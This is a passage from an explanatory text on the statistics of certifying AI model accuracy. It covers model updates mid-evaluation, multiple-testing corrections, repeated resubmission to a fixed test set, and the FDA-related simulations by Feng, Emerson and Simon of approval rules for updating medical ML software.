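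A model that changes during the evaluation is a more serious problem. Suppose a provider updates the model after 400 items, and its accuracy falls from 88% to 79%. The expected total is 352 + 474 = 826 correct answers, enough to pass a single look at 1,000 items, although the version now in use is below the threshold. Comparing the results before and after the update would clearly reveal a drop of nine points but usually not a drop of three, because the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points.

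The evaluator should use a fixed model version if the provider allows it, and otherwise rerun some early items at the end to look for changes. After a known update, only results from the new version can count towards that version's certificate.

### Many models, many benchmarks

Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of exactly 80%, and an evaluator tests each with its own 2.5% allowance. On average, half a model passes wrongly. If each model gets its own random items, the chance that at least one passes is

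1 − 0.975²⁰ = 40%

If all 20 models run the same items in the same order, the average number falsely certified is still 0.5, but false certificates tend to occur together because an easy early batch raises every model's score.

Whether testing several models requires a correction depends on the claim. The 2.5% limit on the chance of a false certificate still holds for a customer who uses one model chosen before the test, but not for a developer who tests 20 variants and announces the one that passed. To keep the chance of any false certificate within 2.5%, the developer can test each variant with a 0.125% limit. This raises the single-look cut-off from 825 to 838 correct answers. Power then falls from 99% to 87% for a model with 85% accuracy, and from 68% to 27% for one with 83% accuracy.

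A milder correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of certificates that are wrong. The usual procedure ranks the models by p-value and sets the cut-off according to how many pass. If ten of the 20 pass, the tenth-ranked model needs a p-value of at most 1.25%, or about 829 right answers. This seems reasonable for a leaderboard, where one wrong certificate among forty does limited damage. Arviv and colleagues compared many pairs of models without correcting for the number of pairs.

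The same arithmetic applies to one model on 20 benchmarks if passing any of them is enough. If the model has to pass all of them, each benchmark can keep the full allowance, as in the robot trials described earlier, but the combined test has less power. A model with 84% accuracy on each of ten benchmarks has a 91% chance of passing each one but a 39% chance of passing all ten.

### Resubmitting to the same test set

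A developer whose model fails will usually change it and try again. If the evaluator reuses the same items and reports the score each time, the developer can reach the cut-off without improving the model.

Suppose a model is 80% accurate, and each change a developer makes to it turns 2.5% of its right answers wrong and corrects 10% of its wrong ones. On a large population these effects cancel, and accuracy stays at 80%. On a test set of 1,000 items, each change typically moves the score up or down by about six items. The developer keeps the changes that raise the score and discards the rest. After about 15 attempts, the score typically reaches 825, while true accuracy is still 80%.

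Using new items for every submission prevents this, but each submission is still another chance to pass by luck, so all submissions have to share one error allowance. If new items are too expensive, the evaluator can reuse the old ones but reveal only whether the model passed. A developer who hears only "fail" doesn't learn which changes helped, so their next version is the one they would have submitted after any failure. Bonferroni's division of the allowance therefore stays valid on the same items. The evaluator also has to keep the number of items run secret, because a model that fails at the last look has probably done better than one that fails at the first.

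Medical regulators have faced a similar problem. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting manufacturers update diagnostic software under rules agreed beforehand, without a new review each time. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated several such rules in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They counted a new version as acceptable if it was better on either sensitivity or specificity and at most five points worse on the other.

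One rule compared each new version with the last approved one. In a simulation, a manufacturer submitted versions that each lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the measures switching roles each time. The rule approved about nine updates on average, and both measures fell from about 79% to 72%. Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. Comparing every version with the original prevented it, but in a second simulation, where versions first improved and then fluctuated, this rule kept approving versions that were better than the original but worse than the one in use.

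A rule such as "no more than two points worse than the current model" allows this kind of decline, but a fixed threshold such as 80% stops it because every version has to meet the same standard.

Feng, Emerson and Simon proposed comparing each version with all previously approved ones, on newly collected data, under an error budget for a moving window of time. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again once the test has left the window. In both simulations this policy made no bad approvals. It was slower to approve large improvements, and bad approvals can still add up over a long enough period. The researchers concluded that none of their automatic policies could limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of good updates, and suggested a full review by human experts every couple of years.
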